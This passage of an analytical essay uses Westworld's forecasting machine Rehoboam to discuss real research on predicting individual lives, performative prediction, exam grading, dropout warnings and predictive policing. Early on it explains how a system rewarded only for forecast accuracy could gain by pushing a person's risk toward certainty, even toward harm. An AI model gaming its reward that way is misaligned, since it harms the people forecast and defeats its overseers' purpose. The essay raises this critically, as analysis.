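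The last column of the table uses a common measure of accuracy, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the bad outcome scored as 1 and its absence as 0. If the forecast equals the true risk p, the squared error is (1−p)² when the bad outcome occurs and p² when it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to p(1−p). Even a forecast that matches the true risk therefore has some average error, unless the outcome is certain.

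By this measure hiring is better, 0.09 against 0.21, so a machine that took account of its own influence would favour hiring Caleb, but only because 10% is closer to certainty than 30% is. If the machine could also keep him away from friends and doctors until his risk reached 99%, the error would fall to 0.0099, less than a twentieth of its value at 30%. Bringing his risk down to 1% would give the same score. Rewarding a system for accuracy alone therefore does not favour the life in which Caleb survives, and if raising his risk is easier than lowering it, the reward favours raising it.

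Perdomo and colleagues used a biased coin, whose bias grows with the forecast, to show that the best-scoring model can exaggerate. For instance, suppose heads come up 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the real chance. The stable forecast is about 64%, which matches how often heads then come up. The best-scoring, or performatively optimal, forecast is 75%, although heads then come up only 67.5% of the time. It is 7.5 points too high, but its squared error is slightly lower than the stable forecast's (0.225 against 0.230) because the exaggeration makes the coin easier to predict.

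Ordinary retraining would not find this forecast, since each round only fits the model to the outcomes produced under the previous one. Someone would have to search for models by their effect on the world. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) developed methods for such a search, because stable models can perform far worse than the best available. These methods can serve benign purposes, since whoever deploys the model chooses what its loss measures. Rehoboam's loss might measure surprises, but if the loss measured deaths instead, the same search would look for the forecasts that keep the most people alive.

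### England's exam grades in 2020

Eleven days before the episode aired, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. In England, these included GCSEs, which pupils usually take at 16, and A levels, which universities use to select students. The government wanted each student to have the grade they would most likely have achieved, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to find a way to predict it.

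Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers submitted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students in order. Ofqual found the grades too generous to use unadjusted, because they would have raised the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Teachers said in interviews that they had generally imagined each student on a good day. Ofqual's model therefore predicted how many of each grade a school would get in a subject from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for how well the new students had done in previous exams. The teachers' ranking helped determine who got which grade. When a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting the earlier years, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no statistical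 method is reliable for such small groups.

Ofqual tested the model on 2019 grades, which it already knew. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90% of the predictions were within one grade of the actual grade. That margin matters, since an error of one grade can lose a student a university place. In the August results, according to The Guardian, the process lowered 39.1% of about 700,000 teacher assessments, 3.5% of them by two grades or more, and raised only 2.2%. Whittaker (2020) reported in *A-level results 2020* that the share of top grades nevertheless rose by 2.4 percentage points, while headteachers complained of volatile results for individual schools and students.

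Carr (2020), in *A-level results 2020*, reported that poorer pupils' grades had fallen further from their teachers' assessments than those of better-off pupils. Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* (2020) that the adjustments were similar across social groups overall, although better-off students lost more at A and A* and poorer students lost more at the lower grades. It found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Even if Ofqual was right, other people's results limited an exceptional student at a school with weak past results, much as other people's lives limit Caleb, because the student had to compete for the few high grades that the model predicted for that school.

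Ofqual had a serious reason for this. Without any adjustment, students with cautious teachers would have lost places to students with generous ones, and nobody could have checked either group's grades. Ofqual meant the model to be fair to the whole year group, and on average it may have been more accurate than the teachers. But that did not help a student who believed she would have beaten her forecast, because the forecast became her grade and there was no exam in which she could prove it wrong. Caleb at least has ten years to prove his forecast wrong.

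The students also had an advantage over Caleb because they could see their grades and compare them with what their teachers had submitted. Ofqual gave way to the outcry. As Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* records, the calculated grades "did not command public confidence", and the exam boards reissued the results, using the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

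A forecast of failure can also be a reason to help. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used the Dropout Early Warning System to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. The system used more than 40 facts about students and their schools, including test scores, absences, family income and race, and labeled each student low, moderate or high risk. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) wrote that a high-risk label should be a "self-negating" prophecy, since it should make a student more likely to graduate.

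They followed about 215,000 students who had received forecasts in eighth grade, at about 13 or 14. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of the high-risk ones. The labels clearly identified groups with different prospects, but they were much worse as judgements of individual students, because most high-risk students graduated. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students objected that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. That figure can only refer to students marked as at risk, because so many of the others graduated as expected.

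Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped by comparing students on either side of the cut-off between risk categories. The state labeled a student high-risk if the estimated chance of graduating, plus a small margin for error, fell below 78.5%. Students just above and just below this line were almost alike apart from the label, so a difference in their graduation rates would show the label's effect. Among 1,888 students close to the line, a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5 percentage points or so. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect may have been substantial or zero. The comparison also provides little evidence about students far below the line, who probably needed help most.

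The weak result may have more to do with the help schools gave than with the forecasts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state never prescribed what schools should do with the scores and did not systematically record what they did. One school might have arranged tutoring for a high-risk student, while another might have done nothing. Nobody had made sure that a high-risk label would lead to tutoring rather than lower expectations, so it could help a student or harm one. The disagreement about race shows how much this matters. The students who wrote for The Markup saw the label as a stigma that fell unfairly on Black and Hispanic students. Perdomo and colleagues worried about nearly the opposite. Among students who were equally likely to graduate, the system gave white students worse scores, so a school that followed the ranking would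 have helped them first.

Forecasts that lead to effective help are also hard to judge by their accuracy. In a footnote, Merton called such forecasts "suicidal" prophecies because they prevent what they predict. If Wisconsin's schools had helped every student labeled high-risk to graduate, every one of those labels would have been wrong. A 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues describes an extreme case in which the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, and the forecasts flip every time the model is retrained. In a school, the system would flag a group of students, and teachers would help them graduate. After retraining, the system would rate similar students as safe, so the next group would get no help and drop out. To avoid this, the state would have needed to record who got help, but it did not.

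Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual forecasts at all. They trained one model on everything known about the students and another only on facts about their schools and districts. Of the 11% of students the first model ranked most at risk, 61% graduated, compared with 68% for the second model. Both groups could improve substantially, so help that raised a student's chances by 5 points would have done about as much good in either. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that forecasts for whole schools were "much more actionable", since a state can give a school more money or smaller classes. But such forecasts would miss struggling students in good schools. The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, and Perdomo and colleagues warned against assuming that it holds in a place like New York City.

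If something similar is true of Los Angeles in the 2050s, Incite does not need most of what it knows about Caleb. A government that wanted to prevent suicide among poor veterans could pay for clinics and decent jobs without records of their childhoods.

### Why Rehoboam does not help him

Rehoboam has the power that Wisconsin's schools lacked. It can influence who gets a job almost anywhere, and it has apparently identified a man in danger years in advance. According to Elderkin's summary in Gizmodo, it decided that Caleb "isn't worth saving or investing in". Not saving him and not investing in him are separate decisions, and Dolores explains only the decision not to invest.

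Even her explanation makes little economic sense. Few employers expect a new worker to stay for ten years, so a forecast of death in 10 to 12 years is a poor reason to reject an applicant for an ordinary job. It makes more sense for careers that require long and expensive training, or if good jobs are so scarce that giving one to Caleb means denying it to somebody else. A shortage of jobs would explain why he works in construction, but not why nobody offers him treatment, which would cost little compared with Incite's surveillance of him.

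Rehoboam might instead be trying to keep its own forecasts accurate. If Serac rewards it for accuracy, a life that is certain to end badly earns it as much reward as one that is certain to go well, and may take less work to bring about. This would fit Serac's fear of people he can't predict. But no one in the season mentions how the brothers trained the machine or what they rewarded, so this explanation is only a possibility that the mathematics allows.

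Serac's stated purpose for the machine, keeping society stable, explains more of the profile. A man who dies alone after years of menial work does not threaten the social order. Advising him against marriage makes a cruel kind of sense, because his death would then leave no widow or children. Helping him would be riskier, especially since he was once an outlier. With health, money and prospects, he might do something nobody had planned for.

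At the diner, Caleb agrees to help Dolores destroy Rehoboam, although he says he is a dead man either way. IMDb's *The Absence of Field* quotes him telling her that at least "I get to decide who I wanna be." She is the first person to see his forecast and treat it as a reason to offer him something.

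## Experiments on whether a person's life can be forecast

Dolores shows Caleb a forecast that reaches at least ten years ahead, and nothing in the season casts doubt on whether a machine with enough data could make one. Social scientists have tested the idea on real families. They give a model detailed records up to a certain date, have it predict something that happened later, and compare the prediction with the outcome. The results of one such test, with 160 competing teams, came out on 30 March 2020, the day after "The Absence of Field" aired.

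### Scoring a forecast

Several of these tests use a score called R², which compares a set of forecasts with the simplest alternative, guessing the average for everyone:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here y is one person's actual outcome, ŷ is the forecast for that person, and ȳ is the average among people whose outcomes the forecaster has already seen. Perfect forecasts score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

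Suppose four pupils finish school with grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0, and the forecaster knows that the usual average is 3.0. Guessing 3.0 for all four gives squared errors that total 2.5. A forecaster who predicts 2.5 for the first two pupils and 3.5 for the others has squared errors that total 0.5, so R² is 1 − 0.5/2.5, or 0.8. A more cautious forecaster who also knows which pupils are weaker, but predicts 2.9 for them and 3.1 for the others, gets an R² of about 0.22. Predicting 3.5 for the weaker pair and 2.5 for the stronger pair gives an R² of −1.6.

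R² is based on squared errors, so a low value means an even smaller reduction in the typical error. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than if the forecaster had guessed the average every time.

A forecast can also be right about a group and still score zero. In the earlier example of 1,000 men like Caleb, 30% came to a bad end when nobody would hire them. A machine that gives each man a 30% risk is correct about the group, but its R² is 0 because it has given everyone the average. Serac could use that forecast to plan for the thousand men, but not to identify the 300 in danger.

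### From birth to the age of fifteen

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) described the competition, called the Fragile Families Challenge, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers had interviewed the parents, the teachers and eventually the children, and had tested and measured the children at home. By the time the children were nine, the data set held 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families. The study's staff had collected data at age 15 but not yet released them, so competitors could not have seen the outcomes they were trying to predict.

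The organisers chose six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), eviction of the household, material hardship (such as trouble paying bills), and whether the child's main carer had been laid off or had taken part in job training. Competitors received the outcomes for half the families and used them to build models that predicted the rest. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

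A model using only four of the thousands of variables did almost as well as the best team's model. Three of the four were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or a closely related measure, when the child was nine.

The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same families. Children with unusually high or low grades were the hardest to predict, and the large errors on layoffs and evictions came from families that had been through a layoff or eviction. Serac, who fears exceptional people, would learn least about them from forecasts like these.

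The task was also easier than Rehoboam's. Competitors could see how half the children had turned out at 15, so they could learn how records from early childhood related to outcomes in that year. A machine forecasting in 2058 for 2068 has no outcomes from 2068 to learn from, so its forecast depends on old patterns continuing.

Six outcomes are too few to establish a general rule, because the organisers might have happened to pick hard ones. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 for the same families, from household income to how often a teenager ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, then chose the best one on one set of data and scored it on another, so that a model that did well by chance would not get an inflated score.

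The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the winning procedure did no better than guessing the average. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winner with a basic model that used only the variable most closely related to the outcome. The median gain over this model was 0.01, and for 31% of outcomes the basic model did better. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06.

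### The outcomes that were predictable

A few outcomes did much better than the rest:

| Outcome when the child was 15 | R² |
|---|---|
| Main carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 |
| Child's height | 0.62 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 |
| Household income in the past year | 0.53 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |

A forecast can score highly without revealing anything new. Cantrell and colleagues built a model to predict height at fifteen from just two facts, the child's sex and how tall the child had been for their age at nine. It scored 0.62, the same as the best model from the full search. Tall nine-year-olds usually become tall fifteen-year-olds, so anyone who had met the child at nine could have made the forecast.

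Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. Part of the reason may be that the study had already asked parents many of the same questions in earlier years, but the difference remained for questions it had never asked before. Adults' lives may also be more settled, since income and marriage are fairly stable from one year to the next for many adults.

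Combined measures were also easier to predict, with a median of 0.06 for scales and 0.02 for other outcomes. A scale that averages several answers about hardship, for example, depends less on chance than a single question about one unpaid bill. Asimov's psychohistory relies on the same kind of averaging.

These figures are provisional. Cantrell and colleagues used half the families (2,121) and kept the other half for a final check. They also used standard methods that government agencies are likely to use, and left open how newer ones would perform, such as TabPFN, a model trained on many different tables of data before it sees a new one. They thought that government registers, with records on millions of people, might give better results, though each additional person helps less than the one before.

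### The Danish "death calculator"

The strongest case for Rehoboam comes from Denmark, where registers hold dated records of almost everyone's work, income, address and hospital visits. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues argued that earlier results were poor because the data lacked detail. Their model, life2vec, treats a life as a text. Each event between 2008 and 2015, such as a diagnosis or a payment for a certain job in a certain town, becomes a short sentence in an artificial language. The researchers first trained the model, a transformer like those behind modern language models, to fill in missing pieces of these texts and detect when events were out of order. They then trained it further to make specific predictions.

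life2vec's main task was to predict which of some 2.3 million middle-aged residents would die in the four years from January 2016. It scored 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which was 11% better than the other methods. The score is a form of correlation, and its square, about 0.17, is close to the best R² in the Fragile Families Challenge. The comparison is loose because the two tests concerned different outcomes in different countries, but it suggests that life2vec's predictions were still far from certain.

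Savcisens and colleagues also looked at people who died although the model had placed them among the safest. The five nearest cases were two accidents, two cancers and a heart attack, none of them easy to foresee from someone's job and medical history. The model also predicted answers to four questions about personality, such as whether a person often speaks for a group. It did better than a simpler neural network on all four, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

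Newspapers described something much closer to Caleb's profile. The Jerusalem Post's *AI 'death calculator' can predict when you die* is a typical headline. The researchers' group, the Social Complexity Lab (2023), published an FAQ, and its answer to whether the algorithm could predict the day or age of someone's death began with "No!" Many reports repeated an accuracy figure of 78.8%. Half the people in the test had died, as The Jerusalem Post mentioned, so a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. The figure doesn't apply outside the test, where most people of that age survive the next four years and a model could be right about nearly everyone by predicting that nobody dies.

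In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, health policy researcher Christina Silcox said, "I would not quit my job and go to the Bahamas based on this." She was not criticising the methods and considered this a limitation of the whole field. In a later discussion, Scientific American reported about 73% accuracy in predicting who would move abroad, but said it was hard to know what accuracy meant here.

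Sune Lehmann, who led the work, was partly responsible for the attention. He told Communications of the ACM that he had chosen to predict death because he wanted something that would interest people, and that he might have picked income if he had known how far the story would spread. In *life2vec*, a set of slides, Lehmann (2025) complained that "nobody understood what was great about the paper." He began his explanation with how language models turn words into mathematics, an approach that in life2vec produced a kind of map of life events. For example, the model received 100 levels of income as meaningless labels and learned their correct order from people's histories.

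Statistics Denmark, which holds the registers, lets researchers use them for science and statistics, but its rules prohibit using a model like life2vec to make automated decisions about individuals, as Incite does. Savcisens and colleagues called life2vec a research prototype and said it would need a fairness audit even to inform public policy.

### Predicting who will have a child

When the false Connells releases the profiles, some of the subway passengers learn whether they may have children. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used registers that covered about six million people and went back to 1995. Others used a survey in which the outcomes of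 only 987 people were available for training.

The competition is also a good test of life2vec's approach, because one team adapted that model to the Dutch registers. Another team turned people's records into ordinary prose and used them to train a large language model. The organisers scored entries with F1, which combines the share of actual new parents that a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who have a child. A perfect set of predictions scores 1. Life2vec and the language model both scored 0.57. The winner, an older technique that combines many decision trees, scored 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did.

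The best model built on the survey scored 0.76, compared with 0.59 for the registers, despite having data on far fewer people. Part of this gap arose because births were more common in the survey sample. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63, still slightly higher than the registers. The survey had a great advantage because it asked people whether and when they wanted a child. A model that used only these answers scored 0.64 before the adjustment, and more than 60% of the submitted models failed to beat it.

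This result makes the season's premise more plausible in one respect. Registers don't record what people want, but a company that reads their messages and listens to their calls could often find out. Rehoboam's most useful data might therefore be the online trail that Joy described, rather than the enormous volume of records that Serac boasts about. But the result also makes the machine seem less impressive, because much of the gain came from information that people could have given in a sentence.

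The competition ended in October 2024, so it did not test the language models of 2026. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried a larger version of the same idea, training a language model with 24 billion parameters on life histories from long-running surveys and giving it 18 kinds of task. They hoped that what the model had already learned about people from ordinary text would make up for the small number of people in such surveys. The approach is plausible, but the Dutch competition is a reason to wait for a direct comparison with simpler methods before assuming that it improves on the earlier results.

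### Missing data or chance

These scores may be low because researchers lack the right data and methods, in which case Rehoboam could succeed where they failed. Or they may be low because some of what happens to people is impossible for any machine to foresee.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, investigated by talking to 40 of the families from the Fragile Families study. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the winning model predicted. They also split the average error of a forecast into two parts:

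$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

X stands for everything the forecaster knows about a person, Y for what happens, and f̂ for the rule used to forecast Y from X. The first part on the right is the irreducible error, which exists because people who look identical in the data turn out differently, and no rule can tell them apart. The second part is the learning error, which arises because the forecaster has not worked out the true average outcome for each kind of person.

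The interviews gave several reasons for irreducible error. The model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy called Charles, but he reported 1.75. He had been attending an online school from the family's basement that term and playing video games there, and his grades recovered after his mother found out. A girl called Bella did badly after her father died. Both events happened after the children were nine, so no survey at that age could have recorded them.

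In other cases the data left out existing facts. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour looked after the girl before school and her grandparents found her a place at a better school. Her average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's average was 1.25, against a forecast of 2.71.

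"Irreducible" here means only that the error cannot fall while the data stay the same. Better records would have helped with Lola and Hennessey. Rehoboam had a record of the words eight-year-old Caleb exchanged with a waitress, so it would probably have had one of Lola's neighbour too. It could also have detected Charles's games as soon as he started playing them, but this would not have helped a forecast made six years earlier.

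*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argued that the Fragile Families Challenge did not show that lives are inherently unpredictable, because it did not establish that the models had come close to the best possible use of the data or that the data lacked nothing important. The Challenge had about three times as many variables as families, which makes it hard for any method to separate real patterns from coincidences. It also concerned teenagers from families that were poorer than average, whose lives may be less stable than most. The paper cited another study in which predictions of hourly wages for people in their forties reached an R² of 0.53. It concluded only that forecasts of individual lives often beat chance but are very likely to be poor with the data usually available, especially for young and marginalised people.

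That conclusion is compatible with the work of Lundberg and colleagues, who expected low predictability in most such tasks but said that studying one task could not settle the matter. The disagreement is over how much would remain unpredictable with far better data. Sivak and colleagues' Dutch work on births partly answers this. They simulated a population in which a forecaster knew everything relevant about each person: their age, whether they had a partner, and whether they wanted a child. The only uncertainty came from biology and contraception, because couples with identical records may take one month or three years to conceive, and some pregnancies fail.

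Even with this perfect knowledge, the best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. For the registers it was between 0.88 and 0.96. These ceilings are below 1, so chance in reproduction alone would prevent Rehoboam from knowing who will have a child. They are also well above the competitors' scores. Other kinds of chance, such as who happens to meet a partner, must account for some of that gap, so a better machine could not close all of it. Nobody has measured how large that share is.

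### Private lives and public events

AI has done better at forecasting public events than individual lives. By September 2026, AI had won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest on a forecasting website where entrants estimate the chances of events in the news. The win shows that AI forecast better than its competitors, but the best forecaster can still be inaccurate. The best eviction predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, had an R² of about 0.05.

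The questions in a seasonal contest must also be answerable within months, and forecasters can consult news reports and expert opinion on each one. There is no comparable public discussion of whether Caleb will marry. Elections and economic figures, like share prices, average over many people, whereas a single bad morning may determine whether a forecast about one person comes true.

Rehoboam forecasts both individual lives and world events, and the season treats success at one as evidence of success at the other. An AI that could accurately estimate the chance of a war next spring would support some of Serac's claims about managing history. It would not show that the AI could predict Caleb's death, or that anyone could forecast history decades ahead. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) explains that small errors grow over time in chaotic systems, so a forecast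 can work well over a short period and be useless over a long one. Serac's prediction of human extinction is a very long-range forecast.

### What more data and stronger AI could change

Serac's main advantage is data, which can grow in two ways. Records on more people reduce only the learning error. More facts about each person reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder, because fewer people share the same combination of facts. Just 34 yes-or-no facts have about 17 billion possible combinations, more than the number of people on Earth. Rehoboam has far more than 34 facts about Caleb, so it cannot look up what happened to men exactly like him. It has to estimate which facts matter and learn from people who resemble him in those.

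Stronger AI could help with that judgement, which is the best reason to think the present scores will rise. But the improvement may be limited with the kinds of records researchers have now. In the Dutch competition, very different methods reached similar scores, and training the winning model on more than about 100,000 people brought only marginal gains. Combining the survey with the registers worked better, raising the score from 0.63 to 0.68 in one test. This suggests that new kinds of information would improve Rehoboam's forecasts more than additional records of the same kind.

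Frequent updates would also improve the forecasts. A machine that monitors people constantly can replace a bad long-range forecast with a good short-range one, much as a weather service does. For example, Rehoboam lowers Caleb's life expectancy because killers are after him, a forecast that requires very little intelligence.

But neither more data nor stronger AI can record an event before it happens. Caleb may meet someone next year who gets him treatment, or lose another friend. Rehoboam can only make such events less likely by limiting his life. Without that control, the most believable prediction in his profile is that he will probably still be in badly paid work a year later. The prediction that he will kill himself in 10 to 12 years is the least believable, because it concerns a rare event and leaves a decade for something else to happen.

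## The outliers, and real programmes that act on predicted danger

Real forecasts do worst with people whose lives take an unusual turn, and so does Rehoboam, so Serac locks up these outliers. Police forces and governments have also acted against people because of a score or a computer alert. Their tools were far cruder than Serac's, but they also had to decide what to do with someone who had not done anything yet.

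### Jean-Mi and the facility in Mexico

Serac detained his brother Jean-Mi, who has schizophrenia, because Rehoboam could not fit him into its plan. According to The Ringer's *The Host Revolution on ‘Westworld’ Will Be Led by a Human* (2020), Dolores explains that Solomon, the version before Rehoboam, inherited some of Jean-Mi's ways of thinking and developed "anomalies" as a result. Serac kept using Solomon anyway, and had it devise the treatment to change outliers like Jean-Mi.

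The seventh episode, "Passed Pawn" (26 April 2020), shows the facility where this happened, in the desert of Sonora, Mexico. According to Den of Geek, Serac at first kept thousands of people there in suspended animation indefinitely. He realised that he could not keep doing this to large parts of humanity, so he turned to reconditioning. The patient wears goggles and relives terrible memories, supposedly as therapy. It works for about one patient in ten, and the others go into cold chambers. TV Obsessive notes that the records list these people as missing or deceased. William, a former Delos executive, is officially dead according to these records, though he is alive and with Bernard at the time. He had sold Serac the personal data behind the treatment.

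Serac's brother, Jean-Mi, is among the sleepers. The Ringer wondered why Serac had paid for so many expensive chambers when he could have killed everyone in them. A recording he left for Jean-Mi partly explains this. The Daily Dot reports that the sleepers are to wait until Serac can edit them into better versions of themselves. He can therefore see himself as treating them, although none of them asked for it. Dolores later knocks out the building with an electromagnetic pulse, and The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld* guessed that this had killed all the sleepers.

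The one-in-ten success rate is weak evidence that the treatment helps patients. A patient counts as cured when he stops being an outlier, meaning that the machine can predict him again, even if he is no happier and no less violent. Caleb, the treatment's main success, went on to kidnap people, and his file forecasts his suicide. No one mentions a comparison with untreated outliers, some of whom might have settled down with age.

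### Caleb and Francis as hunters

Caleb remembers fighting in Crimea, where an enemy drone strike killed everyone in his unit except him and his friend Francis. He also remembers the two of them capturing an insurgent leader, nobody coming to fetch them, and insurgents shooting Francis. Solomon tells him that the drone strike was real but the later events were not. After the strike, the army discharged both men and they went home.

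Caleb then went through reconditioning, and Gizmodo Australia (2020) reports that Francis did too. With a 10% success rate, the treatment would work on both of two friends about once in a hundred times if their chances were independent. Its success with both men is less of a coincidence than that figure suggests, because Serac could give this work only to people on whom the treatment had worked.

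The work came through Rico, the app for illegal jobs. Rehoboam used the app to regulate crime and to disguise the capture of outliers as ordinary criminal jobs. Caleb and Francis could do the work without knowing who the client was or why he wanted these people. The "insurgent leader" was Whitman, who had worked for the company that made the drug the two men took to dull their memories. When they caught him, he told Caleb about the facility and warned him that the system would try to have one of the two partners kill the other. Francis received an offer to kill Caleb, and Caleb shot him first. The false memory of Crimea covers up that killing.

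The A.V. Club's reviewer complained that these discoveries had little emotional effect, but approved of the underlying idea that Serac sees people as just another version of hosts. Caleb fits that description closely because, like a host, he has an invented past that explains his grief and keeps him from asking about it.

The story also weakens Serac's claim to be keeping the peace, since his system commissions kidnappings and sets two friends against each other. Whitman was a danger to Serac because he knew what Serac was doing, and nothing in the episode suggests that Whitman was violent.

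### Hard to predict and dangerous

Serac treats being hard to predict and being dangerous as the same thing. A man who beats his wife whenever he gets drunk is dangerous but easy to predict. It may be hard to predict whether a woman will quit her job to go sailing, but she threatens nobody either way. If Rehoboam calculated a 99% chance that someone would attack a stranger tomorrow, that person would be among the most predictable people in its files.

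Serac is right in one special case, when what can't be predicted is whether someone will be violent. Someone with a 50% chance of committing murder is as unpredictable as possible on that point, and extremely dangerous. But forecasters almost never find such people. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) notes that even a "very high risk" person for homicide might have a risk of 1% a year.

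A forecaster may also have no idea what someone's risk is, as with a stranger who has no records. Serac fears that one such person could bring about a catastrophe. Not knowing someone's risk is a reason to find out more, but it provides no estimate of danger to weigh against years of imprisonment. To show that outliers are more dangerous, Serac would have to leave some of them free, count how many did harm, and compare them with other people. The season never mentions such a count, though it does show Serac himself murdering Dempsey with his bare hands.

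### A test that is 99% right

Suppose Serac built a test for dangerous people instead of looking for unpredictable ones. Among 1,000,000 people, 100 will attack someone. The test correctly classifies 99% of the attackers and 99% of everyone else, which is far more accurate than any forecast of individual lives that social scientists have made.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future attackers | 99 | 1 | 100 |
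| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The test flags 10,098 people, and 99 of them are attackers. A flagged person therefore has a chance of slightly less than 1% of being an attacker. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

$$P(\text{attacker}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098$$

The 0.0001 is the base rate, the share of attackers in the whole population. The 1% error rate applies to nearly a million harmless people, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. If one person in ten were a future attacker, about 92% of the flags from the same test would be right.

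The flag raises a person's estimated risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which might justify a phone call or an offer of help. It wouldn't justify detention unless Serac is willing to lock up about 101 harmless people for each attacker. If he sent everyone flagged to Sonora and reconditioning worked on a tenth of them, about 9,000 harmless people would end up in the cold chambers along with 89 attackers.

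A second check that was equally good and made its mistakes independently would leave about 98 attackers and 100 others, so roughly half the remaining flags would be right. But the second check is usually a police officer who knows that the computer has already flagged the person. An officer who assumes the flag is justified will repeat the computer's mistakes.

### Home visits in Pasco County

In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to list "prolific offenders" it considered likely to reoffend. Southern Legal Counsel, a legal group that sued the office for withholding documents, dates the programme to 2011. The office also looked for children at risk. According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program*, a single D grade in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or being the victim of a "personal crime" was enough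 to mark a student. Wisconsin's schools also used grades and absences, but to decide which students to help.

Deputies made "checks" on people on the offender list and their families. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024) describes 21 contacts in four months with a 15-year-old boy or his family, at home, at his gym and at his parents' work. Darlene Deegan's son was addicted to opioids, and after the programme flagged him, deputies came to her house day after day. She received $3,000 in fines for petty breaches of local rules. Robert Jones told FOX 13 (*Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*) that deputies had come to his home hundreds of times in one year and had arrested his son 16 times.

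This kind of attention can make a bad forecast look accurate. Deputies who keep visiting a house will eventually find long grass or an unvaccinated pet, while a neighbour with the same grass gets no fine because nobody checks. When the two households' records are later compared, the flagged one will appear to have caused more trouble.

Deegan, Jones and two others sued in 2021. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the law firm that represented them, quotes an email in which a deputy said the goal was to get people "to move away or go to prison." Another deputy's list of achievements included helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses. The firm naturally chose the most damaging documents, but they came from the sheriff's staff, and a former deputy had already told the *Tampa Bay Times* that the aim was to make people's lives miserable.

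The case ended in December 2024, just before trial. The sheriff's office paid $105,000 and admitted that its checks had violated the plaintiffs' rights by going beyond the ordinary permission to knock on a door, interfering with family relationships, and restricting people's liberty without due process. The office promised never to resume the programme, and a federal court can enforce the promise.

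The sheriff's office told Reason that it had settled only because a trial would have cost more, and that a court had found its written policies constitutional. In 2022 a spokeswoman said the programme connected past offenders with help and had reduced crime. Her statement gives no comparison with similar places, and without one a fall in crime is little evidence that the programme caused it. Her claim about help is also hard to reconcile with the emails about evictions.

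### Chicago's list of likely victims

People arrested alongside someone who is later murdered are more likely to be murdered themselves. In 2013, Chicago's police department piloted the Strategic Subject List, which used these connections to find people at risk and refer them to local commanders. The first version counted the homicide victims among a person's fellow arrestees and among the people arrested with those arrestees. Recent links counted for more. Police staff reviewed the results and put 426 people on the list.

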